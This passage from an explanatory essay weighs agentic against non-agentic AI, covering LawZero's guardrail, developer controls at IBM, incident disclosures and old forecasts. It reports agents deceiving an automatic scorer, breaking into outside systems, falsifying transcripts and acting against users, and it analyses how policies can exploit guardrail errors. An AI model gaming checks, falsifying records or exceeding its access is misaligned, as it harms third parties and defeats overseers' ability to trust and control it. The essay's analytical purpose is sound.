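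With a proof checker, people don't need to trust the model about whether a proof is correct. Lean's community certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, and about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs. People still have to examine the rest. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

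An automatic check does not by itself make the search for an answer safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also working on problems with an automatic scorer, and they tried to deceive it. Lean is harder to cheat because it examines the proof itself, while the scorer accepted a piece of text as a sign that an attack had worked. If the checker had a flaw, training would still reward exploiting it.

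OpenAI's set of about 4,000 problems would be well suited to measuring how much capability a model loses when it can't act as an agent. The company could rerun the same model, with the same amount of computation, in a fixed workflow that proposes steps, checks them in Lean and continues from the most promising ones. If the model still made progress on close to 9% of the problems, its freedom to choose its own steps would have contributed little to the original result.

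### Which cases come to light

Companies know about most agent incidents only because they searched their own records, and some of those searches were late or incomplete. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review in August, about two months after it happened, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and missed one of its four incidents. It then scanned 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

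Disclosure has also been uneven. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. OpenAI published four more in October. It did not discover or disclose two of the incidents, which it rated as critical, until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it.

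Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied non-public information for the report. But investigators depend on the companies for access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The records may also be inaccurate, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

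Developers' explanations of their models' behavior can change. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered that claim too strong because it had relied on what the models said they believed.

These figures do not yield a useful rate of misbehaviour. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in 12 of AISI's runs. Anthropic's seven runs amount to about one in 69 million of the records it searched, but most of those records gave the model no chance to enter an outside system. Both figures come from tests without the usual safeguards, so neither applies to ordinary use.

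Comparing agents with bounded systems is harder still, because no bounded system of equal general ability is in wide use. Suppose that agents carry out a million tasks with 20 serious incidents, while a predictor answers 10,000 questions with none. This wouldn't show that the predictor is safer, because even at the agents' rate, 10,000 questions would produce only 0.2 incidents on average. The predictor's record is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three incidents in 10,000 questions, which is 15 times the agents' rate.

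Harm from conversation is probably even less visible than harm from agents. A company can search a server for traces of a break-in, but when a chatbot strengthens someone's false belief, the only record may be a private conversation that nobody examines unless there is a death or a lawsuit.

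## Interviews, adoption and past forecasts

Incident reports leave out the restrictions that developers add before anything goes wrong. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about the risks of the agents they build and what they do to reduce those risks. The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services.

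### How developers restrict their agents

Each interview lasted about an hour. The developer ranked five risks relevant to the product, then chose one the team had tried to reduce. They drew a diagram with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and added the controls the team used against each. Lee and colleagues counted how many developers described each kind of control.

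| Control | Developers, out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing actions, responses or formats in advance | 15 | A predefined workflow replaces free choice of steps |
| Validating actions and results | 14 | A second model checks that an explanation fits the recommended steps |
| Filtering data going in or out | 11 | Dummy data replaces personal details |
| Controlling access to data and tools | 9 | The agent never combines a confidential database with Google Search |
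| Restricting tools and their effects | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose |
| Requiring human approval | 7 | A person confirms before the agent deletes a policy |
| Narrowing goals | 5 | The agent handles only easier problems |
| Setting time limits | 3 | The program stops an agent after too many attempts |

The limits on steps, tools, approval and goals all make a product less agentic. Their counts happen to add up to 35 but overlap, since one developer both narrowed the agent's goals and fixed some of its steps. The counts are also minimums, because each developer analysed a single risk and may not have mentioned a product's other controls.

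The developers mostly wanted their products to work reliably. Nineteen worried about inaccurate models, whose errors compound over many steps, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and ten about damage to connected systems. One agent drew the attention of a security team by "trying to find and delete root folder". This could have been a simple mistake or something more worrying, and researchers can't tell which from an interview. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about why companies restrict agents, but little about whether agents develop goals that nobody specified.

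Eight developers feared that an agent would break its rules, which were typically instructions in a prompt. Telling a model not to use a tool is a much weaker safeguard than removing the tool, because the instruction only works if the model follows it every time.

Restrictions also had drawbacks. Twelve developers described a trade-off with performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Six mentioned extra computation or money, and 22 mentioned engineering work. These figures count the people who noticed a drawback but don't measure its size, because nobody tested the same product with and without the restriction. Controlled experiments usually leave out the engineering work.

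One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. This made the product more adaptable but less repeatable. The team valued predictable behaviour more than the agent's freedom to choose steps, so it now runs the product as a predefined workflow.

Seventeen developers worried that the controls were themselves inconsistent, often because they also relied on language models. A checker that misses 10% of bad actions would reduce them to a tenth if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. But if both use the same model and misunderstand the same situations, the checker may catch few of the actions that matter. LawZero hopes to fill this gap with a predictor trained differently.

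The sample came from one company and included only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, so it can't show how common these controls are elsewhere. It also leaves out teams that decided not to build an agent.

### Demand for personal agents

Consumers can now buy agents too. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can use the accounts a user connects to browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked each time. In October the broadcaster CNA reported, citing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

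This is good evidence that people want to try agents, but weaker evidence that they use them for much, since setting up an account takes a few minutes and doesn't show which tasks people later give them.

Even heavy use of agents would not measure how much capability is lost by restricting them. A customer who pays for an agent has usually compared it with doing the task alone or with a rival's product, not with a restricted version of the same system. For example, a customer might happily pay $20 a month for an agent that books trains, to avoid searching for them. A fixed workflow could find the same ticket and ask for one click before paying, so the agent's advantage over that workflow is saving the customer a click.

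Demand also reflects only the buyer's own gains and risks. If an agent sends a misleading email or breaks into someone else's server, much of the harm falls on other people, and the price may not reflect it. Sales figures are more useful for predicting what companies will build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that laboratories try to make AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it.

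### Scoring the old forecasts

Karnofsky expected general AI to advise people by default. At the end of 2023, this looked largely right, since the best-known general systems, such as ChatGPT, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Programmers had already made agents by running language models in loops, as in AutoGPT in spring 2023, but these agents often got stuck. By late 2026, the leading developers were selling agents, and METR was measuring them on tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Advice is still a large use of AI, but it is no longer the default for the most capable systems.

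The forecast Karnofsky gave Tallinn in 2011, with more than 99% confidence, is easier to score. It was wrong if general AI has already arrived. If ChatGPT counts as the first general AI, developers have since turned such models into agents, which Karnofsky had ruled out. If only the agents of 2026 count, the first general AI was not a tool.

Assuming it has, a 99% forecast of something that did not happen has a squared error of 0.98. Tallinn's probability of below 10% has a squared error below 0.01. One outcome can't show who is the better forecaster in general, but Tallinn was right to be wary of a prediction that needed so many things to hold at once. The chatbots of 2023 support Karnofsky's separate claim that a general adviser is possible.

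Gwern expected economic pressure to turn tools into agents. By 2023, that pressure was visible in the rush to build projects like AutoGPT, although few worked well. By 2026, Gwern was clearly right about the direction. However, the forecast gave no date and allowed for buyers to choose tools as long as agents were considerably worse, so it fits both slow adoption in 2023 and fast adoption in 2026.

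Gwern's argument about inference is harder to assess. Under Gwern's broad definition of an action, nearly every successful AI system supports it. If "agent" means a model that chooses its own steps, the evidence is mixed, since fixed workflows have done nearly as well on some tasks and much worse on others.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected agents to exist and be useful, but thought that most of the intelligence would come from training on static data. In 2023, Barak estimated that pretraining accounted for 99.9% of GPT-3.5's training computation, with only a little further training to make it a chatbot. That was a reasonable description of the systems of the time.

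The forecast fits the systems of 2026 less well, since developers now get more of their gains from later training and from computation at the time of use. It has not failed entirely, because pretraining still provides the model that reinforcement learning improves. Its weakness is that a training stage's share of computation can differ from its share of the resulting ability. Suppose pretraining uses 90% of the computation and brings a model to 30% on a test, and reinforcement learning uses the rest and brings it to 60%. Half of the final score came with the last tenth of the computation. But reinforcement learning might have achieved nothing without the pretrained model, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

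Company forecasts can be just as hard to score. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Nothing that happened in 2025 could have proved this wrong. A scorable forecast would name a date and a measure, such as the share of software changes that agents make without approval for each step.

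### LawZero's guardrail and its later agent

Bengio's presentation of his proposal has moved in the direction Gwern expected. When LawZero launched in June 2025, Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* described the aim as a "completely non-agentic" AI without memory. But he had already mentioned a possible path towards safe agents that April, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025).

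In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that he could have explained the proposal better. He had "focused a lot" on predictors that people could use as safe oracles, while the world was demanding agents. He now says that the predictor would soon check the actions of other companies' agents, and that LawZero would later use it to build its own agent.

LawZero's plans for a guardrail are more settled than its plans for a model of its own. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, imagined working with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and said that LawZero might "maybe at the end" have a new model to rival ChatGPT.

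Putting a guardrail around an agent changes how the strategy reduces capability. The agent can still choose its steps, and the loss comes mainly from delays and from harmless actions blocked by mistake. Suppose an agent needs 500 actions to finish a task, and any mistaken block ends the attempt. If the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, about 61% of attempts avoid a mistaken block, but if it wrongly blocks one in 100, fewer than 1% do. An agent that can try another route would lose less, but retrying also gives it more chances to find a harmful action that the guardrail misses.

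Bengio recognises this last problem, and it shapes his plan for the later agent. The simplest design is a loop around the predictor that picks the action most likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. But a clever policy could search until it found an action that the predictor misjudged. For example, if the predictor wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000, a policy that tried 50,000 would find about five that pass.

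His remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and to reject questions it cannot answer reliably. If it recognised nine out of ten of its mistakes, the expected number of harmful actions that pass would fall from five to 0.5. If errors were independent, there would still be about a 39% chance that at least one harmful action passes. The remedy's benefit depends on how accurately the predictor judges its own reliability, and a search for its mistakes would tend to find those it does not recognise.

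It is also unclear where the new agent's goals would be specified. LawZero describes "explicit agency" in scaffold code that people can audit, but in the interview Bengio also spoke of training the agent in a modified way that would give it the same kind of guarantees as the predictor. If training produces the policy, part of what determines the agent's actions will again be in weights that nobody can read. The published safety theorem covers only the predictor, and LawZero lists agentic extensions as current research.

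On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for LawZero, according to the organisation. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, BetaKit reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This is far more than the roughly $35 million LawZero had raised from philanthropists by April, but Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, puts the cost of a true frontier-scale model in the billions. The funding may be enough to test the method at a moderate scale, which would let measurements replace some of the argument about how much capability it gives up.

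### Proposals to limit autonomy

Some researchers would limit autonomy across the industry. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it runs).

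These principles are meant to contain agents, on the assumption that companies will use them. They resemble the controls at IBM, and none requires a system to be non-agentic. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement about research priorities, not a policy document, so it doesn't oblige anyone to follow the principles. It notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

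In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and in favour of powerful tools that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it is narrow, and a general adviser because it is not autonomous. To enforce this, he proposes limits on computation and heavier legal liability for systems that have all three properties.

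Computation is easier to inspect than autonomy, because large training runs need many specialised chips. But a limit on computation would restrict predictors as well as agents, including the Scientist AI, which its designers expect to become safer with more computation. Liability could target autonomy more directly, but if a developer released a predictor and a customer added the loop that made it an agent, a court would have to decide which of them had built the dangerous system.

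In his interview, Bengio suggested a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by methods with strong safety assurances, would not use it to dominate others, and would share its benefits. He now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. A non-agentic design does little to prevent such a dictatorship, since a small group could use honest predictions to keep itself in power.

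### If rivals build agents

Bengio compares the race between companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The numbers below are invented and show one developer's payoff.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shows restraint | 3 | 1 |
| Developer builds agents | 4 | 2 |

A developer gains one point by building agents, whatever its rival does. But if both build them, each gets two points instead of the three they would get if both held back. A developer who holds back alone gets the worst result, and the rival still builds agents.

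A restricted system can be at a large disadvantage even if it is just as accurate. Suppose two companies trade shares using equally good forecasts, but one lets its software trade while the other waits ten minutes for a person to approve each order. The first may take most of the profitable trades before the second can act. In direct competition, a small delay can decide who gets the whole reward, so a loss of capability that is modest in a laboratory test could become severe in the market or in war.

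The most ambitious reply from advocates of restraint is that it may bring no disadvantage at all. Bengio thinks the Scientist AI could turn out to be more capable than current systems, because its training focuses on understanding what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it were so promising. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand the approach because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods. LawZero published the theory that summer, so his first explanation will become less convincing if companies keep pursuing other methods. Wiblin also suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to bet on a different method, which Bengio found plausible.

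A guardrail avoids much of the objection because companies can use it without giving up agents. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for a society that builds agents despite the risks. A company could adopt the guardrail if it prevented expensive failures without slowing things down much. But a rival that left it out might still be faster, so some temptation to leave it out would remain.

Customers could reduce it further by paying for safety. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and the Singapore Consensus describes doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a barrier to their adoption. In the table, a developer would show restraint if doing so won it business worth more than one point. Customers are most likely to pay for safety where they bear the harm themselves, as a bank does when an agent makes a bad payment, and less likely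 where strangers bear it.

Governments could change the payoffs by punishing developers who break an agreement. If they detect a violation with probability p and impose a penalty F, restraint becomes the better choice when

p × F > 1.

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty must exceed four points. Verification is therefore as important as the size of the penalty. A ban on agents would be especially hard to verify, because a short program can turn a permitted model into a forbidden system on a private computer. Inspectors could more easily monitor the large data centres that train and run the most capable models.

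Wiblin reports that critics also worry the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero expects to show its first products in 2027. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it will grow about tenfold in a year. A guardrail designed for the agents of late 2026 would then have to judge much longer and more complicated plans. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches at once. That is a strong argument for funding the research, but it gives rivals no reason to wait for the results.
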